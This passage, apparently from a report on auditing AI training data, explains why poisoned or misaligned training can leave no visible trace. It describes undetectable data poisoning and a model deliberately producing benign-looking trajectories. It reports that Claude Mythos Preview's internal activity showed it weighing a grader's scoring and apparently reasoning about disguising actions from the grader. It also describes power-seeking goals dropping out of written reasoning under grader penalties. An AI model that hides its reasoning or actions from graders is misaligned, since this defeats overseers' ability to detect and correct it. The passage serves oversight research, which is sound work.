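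For example, an auditor who read all 5,000 poisoned number lists in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment would have found nothing wrong and could have reported an upper bound of 0.06% on the contamination rate, even though every list was contaminated.

Anthropic lists several ways training could produce a misaligned model without leaving detectable signs in the post-training data. Individually harmless examples might teach something harmful in combination, for instance if refusals and helpful answers are badly balanced. Labels on single trajectories can't capture this, because the fault is in the proportions. A model might also reason deceptively and deliberately produce trajectories that look benign. Anthropic thinks current models would probably show at least some detectable signs of misbehaviour learned during training, but doesn't expect this always to be true.

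There is already some evidence of relevant reasoning that a human labeling only the transcript would miss. In a small number of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one episode, it appeared to be reasoning about how to disguise certain actions from the grader.

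Training can also remove the evidence. In the scenario about power-seeking goals, the model mentions the goals in early trajectories but not in late ones, because the grader has penalised the mentions. An auditor who sampled only late trajectories would find no mentions and might report a lower rate than one who sampled early ones, even if the goals had not changed. Reading more late trajectories would tighten the bound on the rate of written mentions but give no information about the goals.
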